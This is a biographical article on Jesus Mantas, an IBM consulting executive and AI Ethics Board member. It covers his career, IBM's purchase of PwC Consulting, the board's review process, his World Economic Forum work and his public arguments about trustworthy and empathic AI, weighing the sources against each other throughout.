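# Jesus Mantas: consulting career, IBM leadership and work on AI ethics

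## Education and consulting career, from Madrid to IBM

Jesus Mantas trained as a telecommunications engineer in Madrid and worked in IBM's consulting business for 23 years, retiring in 2025 as head of its business transformation unit. Mantas also sat on the IBM AI Ethics Board, an internal committee. According to IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust*, the board governs how the company develops and uses AI and assesses individual uses that could raise ethical issues. Outside IBM, Mantas belonged to the World Economic Forum's first Global AI Council, which advised on AI policy.

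Consulting executives have a place in debates about AI ethics because companies often pay firms such as IBM to add AI to their purchasing or customer service. A published principle about fairness has no effect until the people on those projects act on it. AIwire (2022) quoted Mantas making a similar complaint, that they saw "little progress across the industry in embedding AI ethics".

A partner at a consulting firm sells projects, staffs them and answers to the client for the result. In a true partnership, the partners also own the firm and share its profits, but IBM's partners are employees. A "managing partner" at IBM is an executive in charge of a region, a unit or a function. In its annual report for 2025, IBM divides its consulting business into Strategy and Technology, which covers advice and building new systems, and Intelligent Operations, which covers running a client's applications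 and business processes. Much of the work involves software from other companies, including SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and Salesforce. Consulting brought in $20.7 billion in 2024, about a third of IBM's revenue, at a profit margin of 9.9 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for the software business.

Mantas is a director of the biotechnology company Biogen, whose *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the best outline of his career with dates. Most of the other accounts are short biographies on the websites of conferences, boards and law firms. They add many details but contradict the filing and each other in several places.

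### Madrid, the air force and Procter & Gamble

Mantas studied at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. According to Biogen, he earned a B.S. in telecommunications and software engineering and a degree in business administration there, and later studied corporate governance at Harvard Business School. Two conference speaker pages, Webit's *Jesus Mantas* and CogX's *Jesus Mantas*, and a magazine profile by Hispanic Executive list the engineering degree as a master's instead. Hispanic Executive adds that he earned it "with honors".

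The most likely explanation is translation. *Jesus B. Mantas*, an entry in The Org's online directory of company org charts, gives the Spanish title, *Ingeniero Superior*. This was the long engineering degree in the old Spanish system, with no bachelor's along the way, and Spain now officially ranks it with a master's. Someone writing for American readers could translate it as a bachelor's or a master's.

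Translation can't explain why the sources differ on where Mantas earned the business degree. The two conference pages name the Complutense, while Biogen names the Politécnica. The conference pages' sentences about Mantas's education are identical, so they count as one source. IFF's *Jesus B. Mantas*, from the flavour and fragrance company where Mantas is also a director, names the Politécnica too.

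Mantas says in a first-person biography, Concordia's *Jesus Mantas*, that they began working in AI in 1991, on neural networks (programs that learn from examples) for speech recognition. This was before any of their dated jobs, and they name no employer or laboratory, so it may well have been student work.

Biogen dates Mantas's service as a second lieutenant in the Spanish Air Force to 1993. The Org lists Mantas as a manager at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble from 1992 to 1994, a job missing from Biogen's list. NACD's *Jesús Mantas*, a biography from the National Association of Corporate Directors, adds that the job involved leading supply chain systems in Spain. These dates place the air force service during the Procter & Gamble job, and none of the biographies explains how Mantas combined the two.

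Mantas's career is least clear between 1994 and 1997. According to Hispanic Executive, he was still at Procter & Gamble in October 1994 when another company, which the magazine doesn't name, made him an unsolicited offer of three years' work in the United States. Those three years would have ended in 1997, when his next dated job begins. Biographies from NACD, Concordia, Global Data Innovation and Mayer Brown say he worked at the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young but don't say when. His time there would fit between 1994 and 1997, but this is a guess based on the dates, and no published source confirms it.

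### PwC Consulting and UC Irvine

According to Hispanic Executive, Mantas joined Price Waterhouse as a manager in 1997 and became a partner four years later, in about 2001. This is more plausible than Biogen's entry, which lists him as a partner in the High Technology Practice of PricewaterhouseCoopers Consulting from 1997 to 2002. That entry can't be right as written, because PricewaterhouseCoopers was formed only in 1998, when Price Waterhouse merged with Coopers & Lybrand. Biogen seems to have applied his last title to the whole period. If so, Mantas had been a partner for only about a year when IBM bought the business.

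The Org says the practice served technology manufacturers, with clients in contract electronics manufacturing, consumer electronics and industrial products. It lists projects ranging from IT strategy and mergers to enterprise resource planning systems, the software companies use to manage their accounts, stock and orders.

One client was Palm Inc., which made early handheld computers. Mantas worked with Palm's staff to build what Hispanic Executive calls the industry's first "enterprise-class mobile solution", a system that let employees do company work on a handheld. The magazine dates it to seven years before the iPhone, or 2000, the year Mantas also gives on Concordia's site. The claim that it was the first is hard to check, but Marina Levinson, a former chief information officer of Palm, gave some support to the general point, telling the magazine that Mantas was "way ahead of the mainstream".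 The Org also mentions innovation awards in 2001 for mobile business systems, but not who gave them.

Alongside this job, Mantas taught MBA students at UC Irvine as an adjunct professor, from 1997 to 2001 according to Biogen. Four weeks into Mantas's first American job, a supervisor had warned that poor English would prevent Mantas from succeeding in the country. Mantas persuaded the school to offer the teaching post as a way to master the language.

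### What IBM bought in 2002

Mantas came to IBM through its acquisition of PwC's consulting unit. By 2000 the big accounting firms were under pressure over their consulting arms, because a firm that audits a company and also sells it consulting has a reason to go easy on the audit. PwC decided to separate the two businesses. Hewlett-Packard bid $18 billion for the consulting unit in 2000 and then pulled out, according to Dawn's *IBM to buy PwC Consulting* (2002), and PwC planned a stock market listing. On 30 July 2002, IBM (2002) announced that it would buy the unit instead, in its largest acquisition up to then, for an estimated $3.5 billion, less than a fifth of Hewlett-Packard's bid.

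PwC Consulting had some 30,000 employees and expected revenue of about $4.9 billion for the year. According to its accounts for 2002, on the filings site CapEdge, IBM paid $3,474 million for the business: $2,852 million in cash, $294 million mainly in restricted IBM shares and $328 million in notes that holders could convert into restricted shares. Of this, $2,461 million was goodwill, the part of the price above the value of the identifiable assets, and IBM attributed almost half of the goodwill to the workforce. IBM said it wanted the employees' expertise in business strategy, industry-based consulting, process integration and application management.

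The sale closed at the start of October. In its closing announcement, IBM (2002) described a new unit, IBM Business Consulting Services, with more than 30,000 people from IBM and 30,000 from PwC. Ginni Rometty, later IBM's chief executive, headed the unit.

The sale turned partners from owners into employees. SEC's *Annex A*, a document on the deal, refers to the consulting partners and staff who would become the buyer's employees at closing. PwC had to separate completely from the business to protect its independence as an auditor. The conditions in the letter from the SEC (2002) included no PwC shareholding in IBM, no revenue sharing and five-year non-compete agreements for the PwC firms that took part.

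Rometty told Consulting Magazine's *Culture on Her Mind* (2002) that 99 percent of the partners had moved to IBM. They had signed their own non-competes, and a retention scheme covered them for four to five years. The magazine valued the deal at $700,000 for each of 2,600 partners, far less than the $4.1 million each that Ernst & Young's consulting partners got when Cap Gemini bought their business two years earlier, near the top of the technology boom.

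Their yearly pay fell too. Eric Pelander, who was on the small IBM team that planned the purchase, explained why in Consulting Magazine's *One on One with Eric Pelander* (2010). Partners are used to taking home the firm's profits as well as pay for their own work, but a corporation has to keep those profits. The cuts averaged about 10 percent for new and junior partners and reached 30 percent for the most senior. In exchange, they got IBM options and shares, plus a promise that some would receive a second round of stock a year later. Pelander said that when the year was up, everyone thought they were above average, and there was friction. Mantas's terms aren't public, but a partner elected in 2001 would have been in the group with the smaller cuts.

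The merger also led to job cuts. IBM recorded a liability of about $601 million for cutting staff and giving up office space, including $283 million for the PwC side.

Rometty said that IBM had adopted PwC's way of organising consultants, in which each person specialises in both an industry and a type of solution. IBM's own consultants had previously specialised in one or the other. Mantas already worked this way, as a high-technology partner who specialised in mobile systems.

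### From wireless systems to business consulting

Biogen lists five posts from 2002 to 2022 under the heading "senior roles at IBM", but doesn't date them separately. They run from newest to oldest, and both Hispanic Executive and a 2021 speaker biography, Hogan Lovells' *Jesus Mantas*, support that order.

The earliest position is senior partner in IBM Global Business Services (GBS), the later name of the unit IBM formed in 2002. According to Hispanic Executive, Mantas first led wireless solutions worldwide, which follows on from the Palm work, and then led consulting for the "enterprise sector" in North America. NACD gives "North America General Business Market" instead, apparently for the same job.

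Mantas then became managing partner and general manager of GBS in Latin America, with responsibility for profit and loss across the region. According to Webit, they lived in São Paulo for four years and led the business through 17 consecutive quarters of growth, which would cover the entire posting. Webit doesn't specify what grew, and an outsider has little to check the claim against.

Mantas then became general manager of IBM's worldwide business process outsourcing business, which Hogan Lovells calls Global Process Services. In this kind of outsourcing, a client pays IBM to run a routine function, such as purchasing. Unlike in ordinary consulting, IBM stays after the project ends and has to deal with the results. Biogen's web page *Jesus B. Mantas* places his North American, Latin American and outsourcing jobs between 2002 and 2016.

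AI became part of Mantas's job around the end of that period. Webit credits him with launching "the world's largest cognitive consulting practice" in 2015. "Cognitive" was IBM's word at the time for the AI it sold under the Watson brand. On Concordia's site, Mantas dates the launch to 2016 and describes the practice more modestly, as one of the first AI practices at scale.

A statement reproduced by The Marque, a site that profiles executives, describes an example of what such a practice sold, a purchasing platform that combined Watson with SAP Ariba, a widely used procurement system. IBM had trained the platform on purchasing transactions and on less orderly material: the weather, non-standard part numbers in contracts, and complicated price structures. Mantas promised results well beyond existing procurement benchmarks but gave no figures. The statement gives his title as General Manager,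 Cognitive Process Transformation, which is not on Biogen's list.

After outsourcing, Mantas became global managing partner of IBM Business Consulting, the advisory side of GBS. Its best documented product is IBM Q Consulting, a quantum computing practice that Mantas announced in December 2017. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to attempt certain calculations that ordinary computers can't manage, and the new consultants were to look for business problems of that sort. IBM's annual report for 2025 still listed "quantum advantage", the point at which a quantum computer outperforms conventional ones, as a goal for 2026. Clients in 2017 could therefore buy help preparing for and experimenting with a technology that did not yet outperform the computers they had.

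### Strategy and acquisitions

By 2019 Mantas had moved from running businesses to deciding what all of GBS, then a $17 billion operation, should sell. Biogen's biography gives the title as Global Managing Partner, Strategy, Innovation and Corporate Development, though other biographies word it differently. NACD describes the job as setting the consulting arm's offerings, alliances with other companies, acquisitions and "thought leadership". The last of these referred to the IBM Institute for Business Value (IBV), an in-house research group that surveys executives and publishes reports, some on AI ethics. During these years Mantas also co-chaired IBM's Hispanic Diversity Council, an internal body for mentoring and promotion.

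IBM renamed GBS to IBM Consulting in 2021. HFS Research, an analyst firm, reported that IBM expected the new name to help it attract staff. Biographies written before and after the change therefore use different names for the same employer, and Biogen's proxy statement still uses the name GBS for 2022 to 2025.

Corporate development is the business of buying companies. Global Data Innovation credits Mantas with acquiring and integrating more than 14 companies, but neither it nor the other biographies name any of them. Mantas probably had charge of IBM's purchase of Accelalpha, which IBM announced on 9 September 2024 and completed in the last quarter of that year. NACD and Biogen's website both say that Mantas kept charge of the consulting arm's acquisitions after moving to the next post, and the date of the deal fits that period. IBM's law firm, Cravath, describes Accelalpha as a global provider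 of services for Oracle software. Its consultants move companies' supply chain, logistics and finance work onto Oracle's cloud applications. Cravath's notice doesn't mention Mantas, and how much they contributed to the deal is unknown.

### Business Transformation Services, 2022–2025

Mantas's last post was global managing partner of Business Transformation Services, the part of IBM Consulting that redesigns clients' business processes and in many cases runs them. It combined work that Mantas had previously led separately. MIT Technology Review's *Paul Papas*, a biography of another head of the unit, dates from the GBS years and describes a team of 50,000 people in consulting, technology and analytics, and business process outsourcing. Papas and Mantas both sat on IBM's Performance Team, a group of senior executives whom the chairman picks to be accountable for the company's results.

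The biographies give different figures for the unit's size. Biogen's website gives $9 billion, IFF, Mayer Brown and Mantas's page at Concordia give $10 billion, and Global Data Innovation gives $11 billion. These can be compared with IBM's accounts, because the company published revenue for a line it called Business Transformation until the end of 2024. That revenue was $8,834 million in 2022 and $9,179 million in 2023, according to IBM's annual report for 2023, and $9,347 million in 2024, according to the following year's report.

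The reported revenue therefore rounds to nine billion in all three years. Ten billion requires generous rounding, and nothing in these accounts supports eleven billion. Mantas may have managed a somewhat wider unit than the line IBM reported, which would explain the higher figures, but this isn't in any of the biographies. IBM regrouped its consulting revenue into the two present areas at the start of 2025, so there is no comparable figure for Mantas's final months.

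Business Transformation revenue rose 1.8 percent in 2024, while IBM's two other consulting lines each shrank by about 3 percent. IBM attributed the increase to projects in finance, supply chain and data. In 2023, Business Transformation revenue rose 3.9 percent, which IBM attributed partly to AI and analytics projects, but the application operations line grew faster that year.

Mantas retired from IBM in 2025. The month isn't public, but Biogen already described Mantas as a former IBM executive in its proxy statement of 25 April. Global Data Innovation lists Mantas as a senior advisor to IBM after the retirement.

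## Role in AI ethics at IBM and the World Economic Forum

Mantas sat on IBM's AI Ethics Board, which could reject AI projects, while running a unit that sold them. IBM has published a good deal about how the board works but almost nothing about what individual members, including Mantas, did there.

### Origins and membership of the board

The board grew out of the work of Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who joined IBM in 2015 as its AI ethics global leader. Fortune (2021) reported that she gathered 40 colleagues to start work on the subject. Green and Lim (2021), in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, trace the board to this group's paper, *Learning to trust AI systems*, which committed IBM to creating it. The board's job at first was to "discuss, advise and guide". Ganapini (2021), in *Responsible Use of Technology*, gives a fuller wording, in which the board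 would also "eventually govern".

That shift from advising to governing may explain why the sources disagree about when the board began. A Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2021) says 2018, while IBM (2024), in a report on the board's first five years, says 2019. Another IBM article says the board "received its mandate" in 2019, and Ganapini dates its co-chairs, Rossi and IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, to the same year. An advisory group may therefore have existed in 2018 and gained real authority a year later, which would also explain why IBM's *Francesca Rossi* says Rossi formed the board and NACD's *Christina Montgomery* says Montgomery created it.

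In 2021 the board had about 20 members, all department leaders, according to Claims Journal. The members named in IBM's five-year report all work for IBM and include the chief sustainability officer, a technology policy specialist, a senior researcher and the head of product management for data and AI software. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of the company's most senior leaders, oversees the board, and a project office under the chief privacy officer helps set the board's agendas, as the co-chairs explain in an article for IBM.

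Montgomery left for General Motors in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025). Betsy Greytok now co-chairs the board with Rossi. IBM has renamed the board the Responsible Technology Board, and its remit covers AI and other new technologies, such as quantum computing.

### From a proposed use to a decision

IBM had more than 345,000 employees when Green and Lim wrote, and 20 people can't review everything they build, so most of the screening happens at lower levels. Each business unit has "focal points", employees with an official role in spotting ethical problems in its work. A volunteer "advocacy network" promotes ethics among colleagues but doesn't decide cases.

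Reed describes the procedure in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, drawing on a case study of IBM by the research firm Gartner. For example, if a consulting team wants to build a client a tool that ranks job applicants, the unit's focal point first asks who will use it, whether it could hurt anyone or violate their rights, and whether its handling of data complies with privacy law and industry rules. The focal point then compares the tool with cases the board has already reviewed and with a list of uses that always need the board's approval. The last step is a check against IBM's principles of fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and privacy. IBM's five-year report adds a question about secondary uses, meaning harmful, unintended ways someone might use the technology.

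If the risk is low, the focal point can handle the case without the board. If it is higher, the project gets a formal risk assessment and goes to the board. The assessment usually results in "guardrails", or conditions on how the team may build or use the system, but the board can also reject the project.

This is quick, and Reed lists faster approval of low-risk projects among its benefits. The weakness is that the board depends on focal points to refer any case that isn't on the list. A focal point works in the same unit as the people who want the project to go ahead. If they miss a problem, or would rather not delay a colleague's deal, the case might never reach the board. It would help to know how many cases the board receives and how many it refuses, but IBM's report on the first five years gives neither number.

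In one publicly known case, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial-recognition technology to spot people with fevers and check for face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined. It concluded that manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy, because no photos would go into an AI database.

Reuters reported that IBM announced it was dropping its face-recognition service six months later, but that interval looks too long. IBM told members of Congress on 8 June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*), and six months before that was December 2019, before the pandemic. The gap was probably a few months at most. Still, if Reuters has the order right, the board turned down work on a product that IBM was still selling.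 The account comes from the board's own co-chair, though, and IBM hasn't said who the client was or what the contract was worth.

### Mantas's membership and "AI Ethics by Design"

IBM's page for the board's fifth anniversary, which would be 2024, lists Mantas as a member. It quotes Mantas as "especially proud" of an approach called AI Ethics by Design, which they said made AI ethics "not only about technology, but equally human centric".

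The page doesn't give the dates when Mantas joined or left the board, so it is impossible to tell whether they had any part in the facial-recognition decision. Mantas mentions "our work with the World Economic Forum in 2018" in their statement, but "our" could mean IBM's work as easily as their own. Since the board consists of IBM leaders, Mantas presumably left it by the time they retired in 2025.

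No public source connects Mantas with any other decision or with one of the board's workstreams. The board's published work closest to his own business is a study of IBM's Consulting Assistants, AI tools for the company's consultants. IBM credits the study to the board as a whole. Mantas isn't among the eight members quoted in the board's five-year report, but this means little because the board has about 20 members.

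The biographies of Mantas published by Biogen, IFF and Global Data Innovation mention the Forum's Global AI Council but not the ethics board. Short biographies leave out many things, and nothing suggests a particular reason for this omission.

IBM published AI Ethics by Design as an internal playbook in 2021. Its content is easier to describe than Mantas's part in it. A team should deal with ethical problems while it is designing a system, when changes are still easy, instead of waiting for a reviewer to object to the finished product. In Ganapini's reading, the team must also think about what happens after release, including misuse, and may have to redesign the technology or change it altogether. For the tool that ranks job applicants, this would mean asking at the start whether past hiring data favoured some groups and whether a recruiter could overrule the ranking.

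IBM backs the method with software and training. One of its free toolkits, AI Fairness 360, has 70 measures of fairness and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, according to Green and Lim. Another has eight algorithms that help explain a model's decisions. But a developer still has to choose among the 70 measures, and the software doesn't settle whether the client should rank applicants by machine at all. Mantas's phrase "human centric" seems to refer to this sort of question.

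Green and Lim wrote in 2021 that IBM was training all its employees in the method and required every business unit, which would include Mantas's, to adopt it. It is unclear how closely consulting teams followed it, and IBM has published no figures on projects that changed because of it.

### The Global AI Council and the toolkit for directors

Mantas's work with the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, is slightly better documented. In May 2019 the Forum created six councils on new technologies to offer policy guidance and look for gaps in regulation. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee would co-chair the AI council. Its members included IBM, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, and ministers from Britain, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates. ETCentric's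 *World Economic Forum Launches Councils on AI, IoT, More* describes the aim as finding common ground on AI between the United States, China and the rest of the world.

The launch reports name IBM but not Mantas. A 2021 biography from Hogan Lovells calls him an "active member" of the council, and Global Data Innovation later describes his membership in the past tense and calls the council the "first". Mantas therefore served during its early years, but the exact dates aren't public. The council could only advise and had no power over companies or governments.

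Global Data Innovation goes further and credits Mantas with "leading the first definition of AI governance in the boardroom". It doesn't say which document this refers to, but it is most likely a toolkit that the Forum launched in January 2020 for boards of directors, who oversee a company's management for its shareholders. (An ethics board like IBM's is a different body, made up of managers.) The toolkit has about a dozen modules on subjects such as risk, audit, ethics and cybersecurity. Each module explains directors' responsibilities and suggests questions and agenda items for their meetings.

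Mantas promoted the World Economic Forum's AI toolkit for companies. The press release for its launch, *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020), quotes him as both an IBM executive and a Biogen director. He argued that because algorithms were becoming normal in every part of a company's operations, directors have a duty to oversee changes to its integrity principles, its risk management and its rules on keeping a "human in the loop".

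However, the credits don't support the claim that Mantas led the work. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership*, the introduction to the toolkit, names Ana Rollán of the Spanish bank BBVA as project lead. It thanks the fellows from Accenture, IBM and BBVA as a group and doesn't mention Mantas. More than 100 companies and experts contributed over a year, so Mantas may well have worked on the toolkit or pushed for it on the council. The biography could also mean that the council led the work.

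The description of the toolkit as the first definition of AI governance in the boardroom also needs some care. The Forum made a narrower claim, calling it the first toolkit to give companies worldwide common ground for preparing their directors. The toolkit's own reading list includes a model framework for AI governance that Singapore had proposed in January 2019.

### The dispute over internal ethics boards

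The toolkit is also useful for judging IBM's arrangements. The World Economic Forum's *Governance*, its module on governance, tells directors to ask whether an ethics board is independent enough to decide "unimpeded by commercial interests", and whether managers' incentives fit the rules they are supposed to follow. Defenders and critics of internal boards disagree mainly about how much this independence matters.

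The practical case for insiders is that they know what the company is building before the public does and can stop it before anyone gets hurt. A regulator usually arrives later and knows less. The Reuters report includes an example from Google's cloud unit, which thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October 2020, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against a financial firm's proposal because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee also ruled out all such deals until someone could solve the problem. According to Google, a sales executive had also wanted a broader ruling after three similar refusals in a year. Clear rules can help salespeople avoid wasting months on deals that go nowhere.

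Critics told Reuters that such committees can't be truly independent, that competition limits how much they reveal, and that companies shouldn't make decisions of this size alone. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought that transparent and independent company committees might be the best solution, but called the idea "utopist". Bill Foster, a US congressman, wanted laws that bind all companies, because he expected any company giving up profit for the good of society to ask about its shareholders and competitors.

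IBM, Google and Microsoft replied that they would welcome clear regulation if it was flexible, and that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. IBM has since argued for rules on risky uses of AI and against licensing. Its current co-chairs compare governance to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks ethics reviews only slow a business down, but it doesn't address Galaski's worry about who is in control.

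There is little outside evidence about IBM's AI ethics work. The most detailed study of IBM is the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), written with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab calls the study "independent", but IBM funds or joins many of the bodies connected with it. The lab is IBM's partner, and IBM had a seat on the Forum's AI council. The study's stated purpose was to encourage other organisations to adopt similar practices. Green and Lim, who summarised its lessons, treat measuring success and failure as future work. Ganapini, who disclosed that she was working with Rossi's team at IBM, praised the company but still concluded that private firms need independent oversight and clear laws.

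Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't fill the gap. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of reviews, reports that the literature describes governance committees as effective. That description is the judgment of people who write about governance, not a measurement of harm prevented. *The Role of Legal Frameworks in Shaping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) warns that industry-led schemes may have conflicts of interest and that non-binding principles may change little.

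Other authors have looked for ways to combine insiders' knowledge with some independence. *SCOR* (2025) points to the software company SAP, which has both an internal ethics committee and a separate panel of outside advisers so that it isn't "marking its own homework". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on how AI companies use their own systems internally, proposes that a staff team prepare a report and a more independent board, possibly of outside experts, make the final decision. IBM's focal points fill the role of the staff team, but its own executives make the final decisions.

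Even a formal power to refuse may not be enough. The review boards that must approve research on human subjects are older and have firmer authority than any company's AI committee. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) finds that these boards can still miss harms or come to serve the institution's interests when they are underfunded and have little expertise.

### Selling AI and overseeing it

Mantas's position shows why both sides have a point. In about 2019 their job included embedding AI in the services IBM's consultants sold, according to Webit, and by the time of the anniversary page they led the Business Transformation unit. Someone in that job knows what clients ask for and where a project is likely to go wrong. They can also order thousands of consultants to follow a method such as AI Ethics by Design, which a philosopher on an outside panel can't do.

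But the same person is responsible for the unit's revenue, and a refusal by the board could lose it a contract. IBM also has a less obvious commercial interest in the board. IBM Consulting sells advice on AI governance, and IBM has built the board's catalogue of AI risks into a commercial product, watsonx.governance. Another member, John Thomas, said on the anniversary page that the board serves as a "role model" for organisations setting up their own. A good reputation for the board helps IBM sell, so the company has reason both to take the board's work seriously and to keep embarrassing cases quiet.

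None of this is evidence that Mantas ever put a sale ahead of an ethical objection. Mantas was one of about 20 members, and the co-chairs came from research and privacy, not sales. Much would depend on whether members step aside when a case comes from their own unit, and IBM's public accounts of the procedure don't mention a rule requiring this.

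## Public arguments about trustworthy and empathic AI

Mantas has written about AI mainly for other executives, arguing that companies should adopt it quickly and that senior managers must take charge of making it trustworthy. Mantas made this case in a press comment on an IBM survey and in a report on business trends. Mantas's essay for the World Economic Forum went further and suggested that AI could strengthen human empathy. An undated interview listed by Digital Podcast covers AI's main uses and how IBM deals with AI's risks.

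### Ethics as a job for business leaders

A data scientist can test whether a hiring tool favours men but usually can't cancel the tool or pay for a slower process, because whoever controls the budget makes those decisions. This is the best reason to treat AI ethics as a management problem. That view fits Mantas's remark, quoted by MarTech Series, that trustworthy AI goes beyond compliance and is "a business imperative and a societal expectation".

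Mantas was commenting on *AI ethics in action*, an IBM Institute for Business Value (IBV) study published in April 2022. Mantas was not one of its authors. The IBV and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,200 people, mostly executives, in 22 countries from May to July 2021. The median organisation had revenue or a budget of just under $3 billion, so the results mainly describe large organisations.

The share of respondents who said a non-technical executive had primary responsibility for AI ethics where they worked rose from 15 per cent in 2018 to 80 per cent in 2021. Chief executives were named most often, by 28 per cent. Over the same period, the combined share for chief information officers and data science teams fell from 65 per cent to 5 per cent.

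Such a large change in three years may partly reflect differences between the surveys. The 2021 survey offered answers that the earlier one lacked, including privacy officer, which 8 per cent chose. The 2018 figures apparently come from an IBM survey of 1,250 executives, and a different mix of jobs among them could also have affected the result. Excluding privacy officers still leaves 72 per cent, so responsibility probably did move towards business executives, though less sharply than the headline figures suggest.

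The IBV asked organisations about seven ethical principles drawn up by an EU expert group, such as transparency and accountability. Between 50 and 59 per cent had endorsed each principle, but only 13 to 26 per cent had put it into operation. Although 68 per cent of organisations agreed that diversity helps to reduce bias, women made up only 6 per cent of their AI teams, compared with 33 per cent of their workforces. These results support Mantas's complaint about slow progress. They also show that putting a senior person in charge isn't enough, since 79 per cent of chief executives already said they were prepared to act.

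The main objection is that leaders may hold the responsibility while people further down make the decisions that matter. Rob Reich, a Stanford academic interviewed for the study, warned that a company can't appoint a chief ethics officer and let every other unit carry on as usual. A later survey of 915 executives, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine*, published in October 2025, gives this objection some support. Primary responsibility was by then scattered, with 19 per cent naming an AI ethics board, 16 per cent the board of directors and 13 per cent the risk and compliance function. Executives most often credited data teams with real influence, and 53 per cent said their governing bodies for AI ethics were ineffective.

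The IBV blames the distance between the people responsible for AI ethics and those who build the systems. Conflicting goals may be another explanation. In the same survey, 62 per cent of respondents reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, and an executive responsible for both will sometimes choose the business goal.

Later figures don't suggest that the gap seen in 2021 has closed. In 2025, 43 per cent of organisations had stated AI ethics principles, 34 per cent trained employees in AI ethics and 30 per cent carried out impact assessments, even counting partial adoption. The questions differ from those of 2021, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In another survey, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Where AI breaks or breaks through*, 70 per cent of 1,000 executives reported unclear decision rights and governance that couldn't keep up.

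Mantas, Lin and Granger wrote in *Seven bets*, a report on business trends from about 2023, that AI ethics rose from 3 to 6 per cent of AI spending between 2018 and 2021. The IBV put the share for 2024 at 7 per cent and presented this as much higher than the 4.3 per cent that executives had predicted. But 4.3 per cent would have been a fall from 2021. If the surveys measured the same thing, the share grew by only one percentage point in three years.

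*Seven bets* contains Mantas's most practical advice on governance. He and his co-authors told companies to keep a fact sheet on every use of AI and the rules that apply to it. An auditor can check that a fact sheet exists more easily than they can check a promise to lead responsibly. The paper also said companies should be able to trace anything a generative model produces to the model, dataset, prompt and seed (a number that fixes the random part of the output), and should train staff on proper and improper uses.

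In the same chapter, Mantas and the co-authors urged companies to move from "adding AI" to "starting with AI", redesigning jobs and processes around it. They saw risks in this, such as cloned voices that got past banks' security and lawsuits over copyrighted art. They didn't explain whether speed or oversight should take priority when a company wants to automate faster than it can document and check its systems.

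### Trust as a commercial advantage

The strongest part of the commercial case for ethics is that a system has little value if employees or customers refuse to use it. In the IBV's 2025 survey, 56 per cent of organisations named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as a barrier to adopting AI. Clear rules can also speed up adoption, because teams without them often avoid riskier uses. Mantas and colleagues made a similar argument about the environment in *Seven bets*, where they told companies to reject "false choices" between sustainability and profit.

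In 2022, Mantas said that the IBV's findings "demonstrate" the business imperative. Energy Magazine (2022), reporting the same study, wrote more cautiously that companies with a broad ethics strategy "may have a competitive advantage". The caution was justified. Three-quarters of the executives saw ethics as a way to stand out from competitors, but they could have been wrong. More than 67 per cent of organisations that considered AI and AI ethics important also said that they outperformed their peers on sustainability, social responsibility and diversity, but this was their own assessment.

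The 2025 survey comes closer to a test. The IBV divided organisations into four groups by the share of their AI spending that went to ethics, including training, tools, staff and outside consultants. It compared how much each group said AI had changed its operating profit. Over two years, the group that spent 10 per cent or more on ethics reported an average gain 30 per cent higher than the group that spent 5 per cent or less.

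The 30 per cent difference is relative to a small number. The IBV's chart of these gains stops at 9 per cent, so the groups differ by about two percentage points at most. The executives also had to estimate the profit caused by AI, because company accounts don't list it separately.

Even if their estimates are right, success with AI could lead to ethics spending rather than result from it, because a company whose AI already makes money has more to spend on ethics and more to lose from a scandal. Such a company may also be better at managing technology. The IBV concedes that ethics spending explains only a modest part of the benefit and that the link most likely reflects how experienced a company is with AI. This is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere in the report that the research "helps resolve this debate".

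A company could produce better evidence by introducing ethics reviews in its business units at different times, in random order. It could then compare use of the systems, complaints and audited profits, and it would have to count the contracts it turned down. Customers' purchases would be better evidence than their stated intentions. The IBM Institute for Business Value reported in *AI ethics in action* that 43 per cent of consumers were willing to pay more than double for sustainable brands, up from 8 per cent two years earlier, but few retailers would set their prices on that basis.

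An executive gains little by admitting that their own ethics committee doesn't work, so the 53 per cent figure is more persuasive than the profit figures. But IBM sells advice and software for AI governance and can profit from both results, because a company that believes ethics is profitable and that it has fallen behind is more likely to hire a consultant. Both reports open with a page on how IBM can help. The IBM AI Ethics Board sponsored the research behind the 2025 report, and Francesca Rossi, who co-chairs the board, co-wrote it. This is a good reason to want someone without a product to sell to repeat the work, though it doesn't make the data false.

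A company must also decide what to do when ethics doesn't pay. The 2025 report gives an example from a financial firm, where a senior manager talks about the "creepy line", meaning that something can be legal and highly profitable and still feel wrong. The manager's team reviewed all 165 features of a credit-scoring model and removed three that had no causal link to a person's ability to repay. If those features helped to predict repayment, removing them may have cost the firm money. Reggie Townsend, who runs data ethics at the software company SAS, told the IBV that sometimes "you just have to take action because it's the right action to take". The profit argument can't justify acting for that reason, though Mantas's phrase "societal expectation" could include it.

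### Empathic AI

In *Empathic AI could be the next stage in human evolution*, an essay the World Economic Forum published in July 2019, Mantas writes that human progress has come from tools that extend our natural abilities. Such tools have done little for the "emotional brain", which Mantas describes as the part that controls empathy. Mantas thinks AI could change this if its designers make it more empathic and centred on people.

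Dialani's UX Magazine article *Empathy In Artificial Intelligence* contains a longer version of the reasoning. It opens by rewording Mantas's first sentences and probably follows his essay further, but other passages seem to come from elsewhere, so the article is only indirect evidence of his argument.

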